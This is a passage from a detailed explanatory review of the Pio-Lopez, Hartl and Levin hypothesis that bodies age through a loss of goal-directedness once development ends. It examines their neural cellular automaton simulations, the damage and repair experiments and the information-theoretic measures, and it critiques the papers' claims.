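# The Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin model of aging as a loss of goal-directedness

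## The hypothesis and the theory of the body behind it

Biologists know much more about what goes wrong in an aging body than about why it goes wrong. *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2025) proposes that bodies age because their cells have finished building them. While an embryo develops, its cells work toward a shared goal, the anatomy of their species. Once that anatomy is complete, the cells no longer share an anatomical goal. According to the paper, the body then slowly deteriorates, even if nothing has harmed its cells.

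Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University. Léo Pio-Lopez works at his research center there, and Benedikt Hartl works at both Tufts and TU Wien in Vienna. Their vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. A setpoint is the state that such a system acts to reach or keep, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. They use "goal-directedness" to mean a system's tendency to reduce its distance from a setpoint, with no conscious purpose implied. In their model, the setpoint lies in morphospace, the space of possible body shapes and tissue arrangements. Biologists call the building of an anatomy morphogenesis and its later upkeep morphostasis. The hypothesis is that natural selection has shaped cells well for morphogenesis but poorly for morphostasis.

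An adult's cells die and new ones take their place, so the body has to work to keep its form. Pio-Lopez and colleagues compare the body to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. In their account, local renewal continues for a time after development, but the shared goal that united the cells of the embryo disappears at the scale of the whole body. They support this with a computer simulation in which a tissue that evolved to build a face pattern in 35 steps gradually loses its eyes, and sometimes its mouth, when the simulation runs past that point.

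### Where the hypothesis stands among theories of aging

Most theories of aging are either damage-based or programmatic. According to damage-based theories, which are more widely studied, repair is imperfect, so faults accumulate in the genome, the telomeres that cap the chromosomes, proteins, and the mitochondria that supply cells with energy. According to programmatic theories, aging results from the genome's own instructions. In the milder version of this view, no gene exists to cause aging, but processes that help an animal when it is young harm it when it is old. Researchers still disagree, and de Magalhães (2026) argues that aging may be primarily programmatic.

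Antagonistic pleiotropy, which George Williams proposed in 1957, explains how harmful genes of this kind could persist. A gene that raises fertility in youth can spread even if it causes illness in old age, because the illness falls in the selection shadow, the part of life so late that natural selection hardly acts on it. The hyperfunction theory more specifically attributes aging to growth that does not switch off. Its main example is the TOR pathway, a chain of molecular signals that drives protein synthesis, nutrient uptake and cell division in a growing animal. After the reproductive prime, the pathway keeps running at a pace suited to growth, and the overstimulated tissues fail.

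Pio-Lopez and colleagues agree with antagonistic pleiotropy and hyperfunction that the cause of aging lies in development, and they concede that their model leans toward the programmatic family. Unlike proponents of antagonistic pleiotropy, they do not blame particular genes. They object that hyperfunction does not explain why the body's self-correcting processes do not direct the still-active machinery of growth toward repair. They drew the contrast more sharply in the 2024 preprint of *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, where they wrote that the trouble is not a failure to shut off morphogenetic processes, since adults need those processes and need them to have a target. Hyperfunction therefore points toward quieting growth, whereas their model points toward redirecting it.

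Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin disagree with damage-based theories of aging about the order of causes. They accept that damage speeds aging, and they think it does so by depriving cells of a clear and consistent setpoint, but they hold that a body would age even without it. This strong claim is hard to test in an animal because no living tissue is free of damage, though a simulation can at least hold the level of disturbance steady.

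The model shares some of its argument with earlier work. Evolutionary biologists have long held that natural selection favors development and reproduction over long-term upkeep, and Walker (2022), in *A Mechanistic Theory of Development-Aging Continuity in Humans and Other Mammals*, had already tied aging to the deterioration of a regulatory process that directs both morphogenesis and morphostasis. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin add the claim that nothing needs to deteriorate first, because a system built to reach a target falls into disorder on its own after reaching it. This is the claim they need evidence for, and it is why Pio-Lopez, Jawanda and Levin (2026), in *Theories of Aging*, present the idea as a third option beside the two families.

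### Cells as a self-correcting collective

The hypothesis depends on cells having a shared anatomical target, a premise that comes from Levin's wider theory of the body. Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, starts from the gap between genes and anatomy. DNA specifies proteins but contains no description of a hand or a face. Anatomy results from what cells do with their proteins as they exchange signals, divide, move, change shape, specialize and die. Levin calls this a multiscale competency architecture, in which molecules, cells, tissues and organs each solve problems at their own level, and the higher levels steer the lower ones without managing every detail.

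Cells could build a body in either of two ways. In a feed-forward process, each cell follows local rules, and the anatomy is whatever results. In an error-correcting process, the cells as a group act to reduce any departure from the normal anatomy. The two processes look the same when development runs smoothly, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that disturb it.

McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, describe one such case, in which tadpoles with misplaced facial organs still became normal frogs. Every tadpole remodels its face as it becomes a frog. In these tadpoles, the organs moved along paths they do not take in ordinary development and ended up in the right places. If each organ simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too.

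A much older experiment shows the same thing at the level of single cells. When a researcher grafts a tail onto the flank of an amphibian, the tail slowly remodels into a limb, the structure that suits the location, and the cells at its tip become fingers or toes. Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *Multi-Scale Longevity*, trace this finding to papers by Holtfreter in 1955 and Farinella-Ferruzza in 1956. The cells that change are uninjured tail-tip cells at the tip of a tail, so the error exists only in relation to the body as a whole.

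Some chemical signal presumably spreads outward from the flank, and McMillen and Levin do not deny the chemistry. They argue that its effect is to bring the anatomy closer to normal. Both experiments are good evidence that cells can correct toward a body plan, but they do not address whether cells lose that ability with age.

### From cancer to aging

Levin's account of cancer follows from the same theory. Animal cells descend from single-celled organisms that fed, moved and multiplied independently. In a body, signals between neighboring cells direct them toward larger goals, such as maintaining an organ. McMillen and Levin describe cancer as a failure of this collective behavior, in which cells cut off from the tissue's signals revert to the goals of single-celled organisms, proliferating and migrating.

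Their main example is another tadpole experiment, in which researchers altered the electrical state of a small population of "instructor" cells, for instance by brief exposure to a drug that activates chloride channels. The tadpoles' pigment cells then multiplied too much, changed shape and invaded the blood vessels and brain, much as melanoma does, although nobody had applied a carcinogen or damaged any DNA. A disturbed signal can evidently be enough to produce cancer-like behavior, though this doesn't show that mutations matter little in ordinary tumors. A given treatment might convert 70 percent of the tadpoles, but within any one animal either all the pigment cells converted or none did. McMillen and Levin call this a collective decision, but such unison is odd if the cells are reverting to individual goals, as the account supposes.

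The aging hypothesis extends the account of cancer from some of the body's cells to all of them. In cancer, a group of cells stops responding to a setpoint that the rest of the body still follows. Pio-Lopez and colleagues propose that in aging, the setpoint stops guiding the whole body and the collective begins to break up into individual cells, causing degeneration and cancer. This would explain why cancer becomes more common with age, but so would the slow accumulation of mutations, so the link alone does not favor either explanation.

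### From the 2023 simulation to the 2025 paper

The idea developed over three papers that are not entirely consistent with one another. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) asked how cells that keep themselves alive could come to share an anatomical goal. They simulated a grid of cells, each of which had to keep its energy above zero. Cells received energy according to how closely their part of the tissue matched the three stripes of a French flag, a standard test in developmental biology of how cells take on different fates by position. After 250 generations of simulated evolution, tissues matched about 94 percent of the flag on average. When the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white, the tissue repaired the stripe within ten steps, but it could not recover from the loss of the entire stripe.

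Selection in that model acted on only the first 100 steps, but the tissue held its pattern for 1,000. The team concluded that long-term stability does not need to be selected for. Two years later, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a tissue that declined after the period in which selection acted.

The designs suggest an explanation. In the 2023 model, cells kept gaining energy according to how well they matched the flag, and each cell's neural network had among its inputs the gap between the current size of its patch and the proper size of a stripe. The programmers thus supplied an error signal throughout the tissue's life. Cells in the 2025 model receive only their own and their neighbors' states. The models also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a tissue keeps its form as long as it keeps receiving information about its errors, which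 is a narrower claim than either paper makes. The 2023 model was also not completely stable. The tissue that the team chose to illustrate matched 96.3 percent of the flag after 1,000 steps, while the average over 20 runs was 87.7 percent, with a wide spread.

Pio-Lopez and Levin (2024) then applied the framework to aging in *Aging as a morphostasis defect*, a review that appeared in *Ageing Research Reviews* as *Aging as a loss of morphostatic information*. Other researchers had already described aging as a fault in the body's "software", which they located in the epigenome, the chemical marks that regulate genes. Pio-Lopez and Levin looked instead to bioelectricity, the pattern of voltages across cell membranes, which neighboring cells share through small channels called gap junctions. They suggested that the voltage pattern that encodes the anatomy may lose precision over time, or that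 cells may lose the ability to sense it and carry it out. Measurements that could decide between these possibilities were missing. Kapsetaki, Pimkina and colleagues (2025), in *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis*, noted that nobody had data on large-scale bioelectric patterns during aging in any living model species.

In the review, the body has a setpoint for its upkeep and the information decays, whereas the cells in the simulation paper never evolved such a goal. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin posted the simulation paper as a preprint on 31 December 2024 and published it, after peer review, in *Advanced Science* on 13 October 2025. Their emphasis changed between the two versions. The preprint's central claim was that evolution had favored development and built in only a little regeneration. In the published version, they add that complex goal-driven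 systems can become disorganized from within once they have met their goal. Pio-Lopez and Levin's 2025 article in *Aging Cell*, *Atavistic Genetic Expression Dissociation (AGED) During Aging*, is a separate study of gene expression.

The authors disclose that Levin's lab has a sponsored research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that works on longevity and aging medicine. Their paper argues for research into rejuvenation by reactivating regeneration, so the company has an interest in the paper's reception.

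### Goals and stable states

A sceptic may ask what the word "goal" adds to "stable state". A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, but we don't say it has a goal. Mathematicians call such a resting state an attractor. Perhaps the normal frog face is also an attractor, and the scrambled tadpoles simply started in states that lead to it.

In the 2023 paper, Pio-Lopez and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it can expend effort to reduce its error from a specified setpoint. They do not mean the word to imply self-awareness. McMillen and Levin even allow a simple form of goal-directedness to a bar magnet moving toward another magnet. They are interested in how systems differ when something blocks the way. An obstacle stops the magnet, but the tadpole's organs arrive by another route. McMillen and Levin take from the psychologist William James the idea that intelligence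 is the ability to reach the same end by different means, and treat it as a matter of degree.

Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin defend this vocabulary on practical grounds. They point out that human brains also run on chemistry, so a complete chemical account of a process does not rule out describing it in terms of goals. They judge such a description by whether it helps people predict and control the system and discover new things. Planarian flatworms are perhaps their best case. A brief treatment that changes a worm's voltage pattern can produce an animal with two heads, and its fragments keep regenerating as two-headed worms even though their genes are normal. It is natural to describe this as a change to the worm's target shape, like changing a thermostat's setting without rewiring it.

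A sceptic can also explain the flatworms without goals, since a system with several attractors can move from one to another after a brief disturbance and stay there. McMillen and Levin themselves write of embryonic cells cooperating toward an attractor. The flatworms show that talk of goals can be useful, but they don't settle whether it is necessary.

A thermostat goes on holding the temperature for years after the room warms up. If the adult anatomy is a setpoint of that kind, the body should start maintaining it once it is complete, so completion alone cannot explain decline. The hypothesis requires a different kind of goal, one that guides cells to an anatomy without keeping them there. A sceptic would say that selection favored tissues that had the right form at the right time, and that this form was never fully stable. This restatement fits the result of the simulation but drops the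 paper's analogy with animal behavior, in which living systems degrade when they have nothing to pursue. The language of goals can still suggest experiments. If old tissue retains some trace of its setpoint, a simple signal might restore an organ without anyone having to direct each cell.

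## How the simulated tissue is built and why it declines

Pio-Lopez and colleagues test their hypothesis on a neural cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbors. In classic examples such as Conway's Game of Life, a programmer writes the update rule by hand, but in a neural cellular automaton the rule is a small neural network, and every cell uses a copy of the same one. Cells can still behave differently because their neighbors and histories differ, much as skin and nerve cells differ despite sharing a genome.

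### The grid and the update rule

The tissue is a 16-by-16 grid of 256 cells. Each cell's state consists of four numbers between −3 and 3. The first three stand for the possible cell types, background, face and organ (the eyes and the mouth share a type), and the largest determines the cell's type. For example, a cell with the values 1.2, 2.5 and −0.4 is a face cell, and it becomes an organ cell only if the third number becomes the largest. The fourth number, the hidden channel, has no preset meaning, but neighboring cells can read it, so it can evolve to carry signals.

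At every step, each cell changes its state by the same formula:

new state = old state + action + noise

The action is the neural network's output and can change each of the four numbers by at most 1 in either direction. The noise is a random amount, typically about 0.125, an eighth of the largest possible action. The program then limits each value to between −3 and 3. No cell divides, moves or dies, so the model leaves out the cell turnover of a real body, and the tissue can age only in the sense that its cells take on the wrong types.

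Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin took the network's design from *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024), which used it to study how capable cells affect the course of evolution. The network first processes the state of the cell and of each of its eight neighbors separately. It then averages the nine results and passes the average to a controller, which has a private memory and produces the cell's action. Because of the averaging, a cell cannot distinguish the neighbor on its left from the one on its right, or even its own state from theirs.

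A rule of this kind treats all directions the same. If all 256 cells started in the same state, nothing would reliably put the eyes at the top of the face and the mouth at the bottom. The cells therefore need different starting states, which evolve to encode the layout of the face. Once the simulation is running, only the cells' changing states and memories hold this layout, and no cell can access the original. This probably matters for the decline, since noise in those states and memories degrades the only record of where the organs belong.

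### How evolution selects the tissue

The genome of a simulated tissue is a list of numbers in two parts. One part gives the starting state of every cell, which takes 1,024 numbers for 256 cells. The other gives the weights of the shared neural network, which determine how it turns inputs into actions. Development therefore begins with a full grid of cells that have individual starting values, rather than with a single egg cell, and consists of 35 updates.

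An algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) selects the genomes. It draws a batch of genomes at random from a bell-shaped distribution, lets each one develop, and scores the results. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the genomes that did best and draws the next batch. In the 2024 study, Hartl and colleagues typically used batches of 96 genomes for up to 2,000 generations. They let each genome develop eight times and averaged the scores, so that a genome could not succeed because of favorable noise in a single run.

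The cells receive no information about the score, no clock signal and no measure of their own age. Nothing in the program therefore marks step 35 as the end of development, and only the selection algorithm uses that number.

The fitness score has three terms:

r = (2n − 256) + (reward × steps with the whole target in place) − (penalty × steps without change)

Here n is the number of cells that have the right type. The first term is by far the most important during development. It equals 256 when every cell is right, and each wrong cell lowers it by 2. On this term alone, a score of 200 means that 228 cells are right and 28 are wrong, and a tissue with half its cells right scores zero.

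The second term adds a small reward for every step at which the entire face is correct, which favors tissues that complete the face early and maintain it. The third subtracts a penalty each time no cell changes type from one step to the next. Pio-Lopez and colleagues included it to keep development from stalling.

### The decline after step 35

The resulting tissue completes the face after about 20 steps and holds it until step 35. Pio-Lopez and colleagues then ran it for 1,500 steps, about 43 times the developmental period, without further selection. They repeated the run 50 times. The average score rose steeply during development and then fell slowly, mainly because the tissues lost organs.

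Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin describe four of the runs in detail. Two tissues with close to average scores each lost one eye at about step 600 to 700 and the other by about step 900, but kept their mouths. A third eventually lost its mouth as well, and the fourth kept an approximate face for an exceptionally long time. All four kept the round outline of the face. The eyes may be the most fragile part because they are small. An eye cell has many face cells among its neighbors, and the network averages over all of them. The mouth covers more of the grid, and the outline is larger still.

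All 50 tissues grew from a single evolved genome and differed only in the random noise they were exposed to. Pio-Lopez and colleagues write that the decline is a systematic feature of their framework and not a peculiarity of this genome, but they do not show long runs of other genomes in the main text. Tissue grown from another successful genome might lose its mouth first or keep its eyes indefinitely.

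A tissue can also lose points while its cells stay the same, because the penalty for steps without change accumulates over a long run. In a later experiment, Pio-Lopez and colleagues repaired tissues as they declined, and some scores settled near 200. If only the first term counted, that score would mean 28 wrong cells, but they attribute the missing 56 points to the penalty. The falling curve of the main run may therefore exaggerate how much of the face has gone. Pictures of the grid show the loss of the eyes, so the decline itself is not an artifact of the scoring.

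### Whether the cells lose a goal

Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that cells may lose some of their developmental "policies" once they have built the face. In the main run, however, the network's weights never change, although the cells' states and memories drift. A cell at step 900 would take the same action as a cell at step 10 if it had the same inputs and memory.

One can still say that the tissue as a whole loses its goal-directedness, since it moves closer to the face for the first 20 steps and away from it hundreds of steps later. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain why the tissue first builds the eyes and later loses them under the same rule. The sceptic has a simpler explanation, which is that the form was never fully stable and noise or slow drift eventually carries the tissue into a more stable pattern without eyes. Pio-Lopez and colleagues come close to this explanation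 when they remark that a plain disc without facial features may be a more probable state.

The tissue also probably evolved with some goal of upkeep, because the second term of the fitness score rewards holding the finished face, although only within the first 35 steps. In the preprint, Pio-Lopez and colleagues wrote that they had evolved the automata for "morphogenesis and morphostasis tasks", a phrase that does not appear in the journal version.

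In the 2024 study, Hartl and colleagues evolved tissues of 8 by 8 cells to form a Czech flag in 25 steps. A score of 64 meant the flag was complete, which they called morphogenesis. Tissues that also held the flag could reach 70.25, and they called a score of about 70 morphostasis. They then ran selected tissues for 100 steps, at noise levels the tissues had not encountered during evolution. Many kept the flag, and the team reported that tissues selected over a short development could maintain their pattern for much longer. One exception was a tissue evolved without noise, which kept the flag perfectly in some runs and lost it quickly in others when the team added noise.

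These results are compatible with those of 2025, because 100 steps is only four times the flag's developmental period, and the typical face still had both eyes at 17 times its own. If Hartl and colleagues had followed their flags for as long, they might have seen them fail too. But the two papers interpret similar behavior in nearly opposite ways. The 2024 paper treats a pattern's persistence beyond the period of selection as evidence that the cells had learned upkeep, while the 2025 paper treats its eventual loss as evidence that they had not. The cells seem to have learned a limited form of upkeep, enough to maintain the pattern for several hundred steps.

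In the 2024 study, Hartl and colleagues typically set the reward at 0.25 per step and the penalty for steps without change at 0.5. If the penalty also applied to a finished pattern, a tissue that kept its completed flag unchanged would lose more than it gained at every step. It evidently did not apply, because the maximum of 70.25 is exactly 64 plus 25 rewards of 0.25, with nothing subtracted. Hartl and colleagues also describe the penalty as a discount for getting stuck in a "suboptimal pattern".

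Pio-Lopez and colleagues drop that qualification in the 2025 paper and describe a penalty on static behavior in general. Their main text gives no values for the two weights. If their program did penalize a finished face for not changing, selection would have favored tissues that keep changing, and the later loss of the eyes could be partly caused by the scoring. Evolving the tissue again with the penalty set to zero would show whether the penalty contributed to that loss.

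### The role of noise

Pio-Lopez and colleagues write in the abstract that aging emerges "even without noise or programmed degeneration", but every step of the main run includes noise at a level of 0.125. They may mean without noise beyond this baseline, since they elsewhere describe the default run as having no added noise. They do not report a run with the noise switched off in the main text.

The baseline noise would badly scramble even a perfect face after 576 steps if the cells did nothing to correct it. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 576 steps, the uncorrected error in each number would typically be 0.125 × √576 = 3, which is as far from zero as the program allows a value to go. The typical simulated face still had both eyes at that point, so its cells must have kept correcting errors long after the face was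 complete.

The noise also affected how the tissue evolved. Hartl and colleagues found that, without noise, evolution solves the task most quickly by encoding the finished pattern in the starting states, which leaves the cells little to do. With strong noise, this shortcut fails, and the cells have to evolve the ability to actively correct their states. Pio-Lopez and colleagues therefore had good reason to include noise while the tissue was evolving, though they could have removed it afterward.

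The missing run, which would only require setting the noise level to zero, would help test the claim that a body would age even without damage. A supporter of damage-based theories could say the main run illustrates their view, because the tissue faces a constant stream of small errors and repairs them well but imperfectly until some become permanent. Without noise, the model would be deterministic, and all 50 runs would be identical. If the eyes still disappeared, the decline would come from the rule itself, as Pio-Lopez and colleagues propose, whereas if the face lasted, the decline would depend on noise.

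### Growth without selection for upkeep

An older experiment helps show what a tissue does when it hasn't been trained for the long run. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, including Levin, trained automata to grow images from a single cell. They adjusted the network's weights by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, rather than by simulated evolution.

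Some of their automata learned only to produce the image. When the researchers let these keep running, some patterns exploded across the grid and others decayed. A few happened to be almost stable, or even regrew missing parts. The researchers trained other automata to maintain the pattern for a long time, and these often gained some ability to regenerate as well. Distill, which published the work, describes the outcome in its *Thread* on self-organizing systems as a "robust and persistent set of dynamics".

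The comparison supports part of the aging hypothesis, that a system can learn to build a pattern without learning to maintain it. The same kind of automaton can also learn to do both, so cells that follow a shared local rule do not inevitably decline.

The variety of outcomes is harder to reconcile with the claim that reaching a goal leads to disorder. All the growth-only automata had completed the same kind of task, but afterward some grew uncontrollably, some decayed and some barely changed. It looks as though training determined their behavior only up to a certain step, and what happened after that depended on chance. Pio-Lopez and colleagues mention this work but report only the uncontrolled growth. Their own tissue could not grow this way because its cells fill the grid from the start.

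Evolutionary biologists would call the period after step 35 a selection shadow. In animals, selection weakens gradually with age because some individuals still reproduce late in life, but in the simulation it stops completely after step 35. Pio-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that behavior beyond that point is not subject to selection and may be "ill-defined or ambiguous". Oddly, they also list the selection shadow among the things their model leaves out.

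The tissue in the main run may therefore decline only because evolution did not select for upkeep after step 35. This explanation does not require that completing a goal has any effect of its own, and much of the hypothesis agrees with it. When Pio-Lopez and colleagues say that cells lack a goal of upkeep because evolution did not select for one, they are describing a selection shadow in cybernetic terms. They add only the claim that a system becomes disorganized because it has finished its task. The main run cannot isolate that effect, because any decline after step 35 follows both the completion of the face, at about step 20, and the end of selection.

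The obvious control is a tissue whose fitness is also scored at much later steps, such as 500 or 1,000. If it kept its eyes, that would support the selection-shadow account, but Pio-Lopez and colleagues would presumably expect the same result, since in their terms the tissue would have acquired upkeep as a goal. They name this experiment as future work, comparing a tissue trained only to build its anatomy with one that has also learned to regenerate and maintain it. A more telling experiment would be to evolve many tissues for growth alone and run them all without noise. If nearly all of them lost their organs, completion might have the effect they propose, whereas a mixture of stable and unstable faces would suggest that their tissue happened to be one of the unstable ones.

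## What speeds the decline and what repairs it

The main run leaves out most of the damage that accumulates in a real body. To test its effects, Pio-Lopez and colleagues impaired the cells of the same evolved tissue in four ways, making each impairment worse over 1,000 steps. They conclude that all four speed aging but none is its primary cause, because the tissue also declines without them.

### Four kinds of damage

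In one experiment, the noise in the cells' states rose steadily from 0 to 1. The tissue matched the main run at first, then collapsed at about step 380 to 400, when the noise was about three times its usual level of 0.125. Pio-Lopez and colleagues liken this to misdifferentiation, in which cells become the wrong type. The main run includes a milder form of the same damage.

In another experiment, cells acted less and less often. At each step, a cell carried out its action with probability P and otherwise did nothing, while the noise stayed at 0.125. The probability fell from 1 to 0 according to the formula

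P = sin⁴[(π/2) × (1 − t/1000)]

where t is the number of steps so far. The tissue scored about as well as in the main run until about step 800, when it collapsed. The formula gives a probability of 25 percent at step 500 and about 4 percent at step 700. At step 800, the angle is 18 degrees, its sine is 0.309, and the fourth power of 0.309 is about 0.009. The cells were then acting less than 1 percent of the time.

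The tissue can apparently tolerate such inactive cells because errors build up slowly. After 64 steps without acting, a cell's typical error in each number is 0.125 × √64 = 1, the most that a single action can correct. The average wait between actions reaches 64 steps at about step 770, shortly before the collapse. This rough estimate suggests that the face fails when errors build up faster than the cells can correct them. Hartl and colleagues had also found that cells do not need to act constantly, since their flag tissues evolved fastest at the same noise level of 0.125 when cells acted only a quarter of the time.

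Pio-Lopez and colleagues also closed a growing share of the links between neighboring cells, chosen at random, and never reopened them. The tissue collapsed at about step 500, when each cell had lost half its links. They compare closing these links to the closing of gap junctions in living tissue. The comparison is imperfect because the program replaces the state of a disconnected neighbor with zeros, which a cell may not be able to distinguish from the state of a real neighbor. False signals, as well as missing ones, may therefore have contributed to the collapse.

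The last kind of damage affected the neural network. At every step, the program added a small random number, typically about 0.01, to each of the network's weights. By the end of the run, each weight had typically changed by about 0.01 × √1000, or 0.32. Most tissues kept a high-scoring face for all 1,000 steps. Some failed early, with scores near zero, and others declined gradually to a score of about 100, which corresponds to 178 of the 256 cells being right on the first term of the fitness score. In the preprint, Pio-Lopez and colleagues called the tissue "incredibly brittle" based on this result. In the journal version, they described the same result by calling the tissue "incredibly resistant" to this damage, which is the better description.

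The experiment on weights therefore gives little support to the claim that all four kinds of damage speed aging. The early failures may lower the average score, but most tissues did not fail. In the main run, a typical undamaged tissue had lost both eyes by about step 900, so if the high-scoring tissues still had theirs, most of the damaged tissues kept their eyes longer. It is more accurate to say that changing the weights makes a tissue's fate less predictable. The experiment is also a poor model of mutation in an aging body, because every cell received the same changes, whereas cells in a body accumulate different mutations. Pio-Lopez and colleagues leave that case to future work.

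The other three experiments show that damage can destroy the face early, but not in the usual way. Undamaged tissue loses its eyes one at a time and keeps its outline. Under rising noise, the tissue holds its pattern and then loses all of it quickly, which Pio-Lopez and colleagues interpret as "rapid aging/dying". This may not be the ordinary decline at a higher speed. The experiments mainly show how much disturbance the cells can correct before they fail.

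### Three measures of information

Pio-Lopez and colleagues then looked for signs of the decline in how cells store and exchange information. They used two measures from *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, in which Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) applied them to simpler cellular automata.

Active information storage is how much a cell's past helps to predict its next state. At a given step, it equals

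log₂ [p(next state, given the cell's past) / p(next state)]

where p stands for probability. Suppose a cell switches between face and organ at every step. Without knowing its past, one would give each type a probability of one half. The past makes the next type certain, so the storage is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. A cell that never changes has a storage of zero, because its next state was certain anyway.

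Transfer entropy is how much a neighbor's state adds to that prediction:

log₂ [p(next state, given the cell's past and the neighbor's state) / p(next state, given the cell's past)]

If a cell always copies what a randomly changing neighbor did one step earlier, the cell's own past doesn't help predict its next state, but the neighbor's current state determines it. With two equally likely types, the transfer is again 1 bit. Either measure can be negative at a single step, when the extra information makes the actual outcome seem less likely, but its long-run average cannot.

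Spatial entropy is a different kind of measure, which describes the whole grid at one moment:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of cells that have type s, and the sum runs over the three types. Despite its name, spatial entropy ignores where the cells are. For example, a tissue with 8 background cells, 4 face cells and 4 organ cells has a spatial entropy of 1.5 bits. If someone shuffles the cells at random, the face disappears, but the entropy is still 1.5 bits because the shares have not changed. If the organ is lost because its cells turn into face cells, the entropy falls to 1 bit.

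Geographers and statisticians know this problem well. In *Measuring heterogeneity in urban expansion via spatial entropy*, Altieri, Cocchi and Roli (2018) point out that a compact city and a scattered one have the same entropy if they cover the same share of the land. They describe alternatives that account for location, for instance by using pairs of places and the distance between them. Such a measure would have suited the simulated face better.

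The table shows what Pio-Lopez and colleagues report for each kind of run, including one that combined rising noise with less frequent action.

| Run | Active information storage | Transfer entropy | Spatial entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Falls | Falls on average, but rises at times in some tissues | Falls slowly |
| Rising noise | Rises at about step 600 | Rises at about step 600 | Described both as falling and as very high |
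| Less frequent action | Rises late in the run | Rises late in the run | Very high |
| Noise and less frequent action | Rises more than with noise alone | Rises more than with noise alone | Very high |
| Closed links | Rises after about step 500 | Rises and falls | Falls sharply after about step 500 |
| Changed weights | Falls, then rises slightly | Near zero after development | Differs between tissues |

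According to the paper's abstract, aging "correlates with increased active information storage and transfer entropy". But in the undamaged run, which is the paper's model of aging, both measures fall. They rise together only when noise increases, cells act less often, or both. The correlation therefore holds for some kinds of severe damage but not for the ordinary decline.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that information flow is low in the undamaged tissue because the system treats its goal as reached, and that the high transfer under noise may reflect the cells' attempts to recover. A simpler explanation is that neither average can exceed the uncertainty about a cell's next state, so both must be close to zero in any pattern that hardly changes, whether or not it has a goal. When noise makes the cells change type often, their next states are less certain and both averages can rise.

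The results for spatial entropy are harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. In one passage, Pio-Lopez and colleagues write that entropy decreases as noise rises and the cells approach a nearly random distribution. In another, they associate random distributions with very high entropy and give noise as an example. The second statement agrees with the formula if "random" means that the three cell types are about equally common, since an equal mix has the maximum entropy, about 1.58 bits. Pio-Lopez and colleagues also use entropy to distinguish tissues that lose structure from tissues that fill with random cell types. This distinction is sound with respect to the proportions of cell types.

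### The claimed memory of lost organs

Pio-Lopez and colleagues also mapped storage and transfer across the grid. In their example tissue, the eyes had disappeared by step 500, but until step 800 both measures stayed high where the eyes had been. They report high storage at the eye positions in 100 percent of cases and conclude that the tissue retains a memory of its lost organs.

This finding is compatible with the fall in average storage, because the eyes take up only a small part of the grid. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes more generally that averages over a cellular automaton reveal nothing about its local structures.

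However, cells can have high storage without still containing a trace of the eye. As Lizier and colleagues explain, a local value is calculated for one moment but depends on probabilities estimated from all the observations. Suppose a cell belongs to an eye for 500 steps and then to the face for 300, so that it is a face cell for only 37.5 percent of the record. After the eye has gone, the cell's recent past predicts almost perfectly that it will remain a face cell, so its storage is about log₂(1/0.375), or 1.4 bits. A cell that was a face cell throughout has a storage of zero. A map of storage at step 800 would therefore show the outline of the eye even if the former eye cells had become identical to the other face cells in every respect.

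In this example, the memory of the eye is in the researchers' records and not in the tissue. The objection applies if Pio-Lopez and colleagues estimated the probabilities separately for each cell over the whole run. They do not specify in the main text whether they did. They describe the high storage as a lingering effect of the role these regions once played, which fits the example.

The tissue may still hold a trace of where the eyes were, because each cell has a hidden channel and a private memory, and either could preserve some difference between former eye cells and ordinary face cells. One could test this by taking many tissues at step 800 and trying to locate the former eyes from the cells' current states alone. If that worked, the tissue would contain the information regardless of the storage measure's result.

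### Repairing the organs

The apparent memory led Pio-Lopez and colleagues to try restoring the organs. They followed ten tissues for 1,000 steps and scored the left eye, the right eye and the mouth separately by the share of each organ's cells that had the correct type. When an organ's score fell below 60 percent, they reset some of its cells to their states at the start of development and erased those cells' private memories. They then left the organ alone for at least 25 steps.

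Resetting every cell of the failing organ worked badly. The organ improved briefly, dissolved again, and needed another reset after about 25 steps. Changing the delay between resets made little difference, and the tissues scored only slightly better than unrepaired ones.

Resetting only the cells that had the wrong type worked much better. About 5 to 15 interventions were enough to keep the organs intact, and some tissues settled into a steady state. Pio-Lopez and colleagues do not explain in detail why the more limited treatment succeeds. It probably works because the organ's correct cells stay in place and anchor it. A cell's initial state evolved to develop among neighbors that were also in their initial states. When the whole organ starts again inside an adult face, many of its cells are next to mature face cells, a situation they did not evolve to handle.

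In a further version, Pio-Lopez and colleagues included the cells around the edge of each eye but left out the edge of the mouth, which was already more stable. Resetting everything, edges included, worked no better than before. Resetting only the wrong cells of the eye and its edge reduced the number of interventions to 5 or 6 on average, and in some tissues one or two were enough. They conclude that the boundaries between organs matter for repair.

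The two conditions are not fully comparable. The edge cells also counted toward the score that triggered an intervention, so the researchers intervened at a different stage of the damage, and each intervention could reset more cells. The total number of cells reset would be a fairer measure of how much help the tissue needed, but the main text does not report it. Ten tissues is also a small sample for judging an average.

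The John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the work, summarizes the result with a comparison the researchers did not make. It says a tissue needed far fewer interventions to regrow a lost eye than to grow a new one from scratch.

### Where the information for repair comes from

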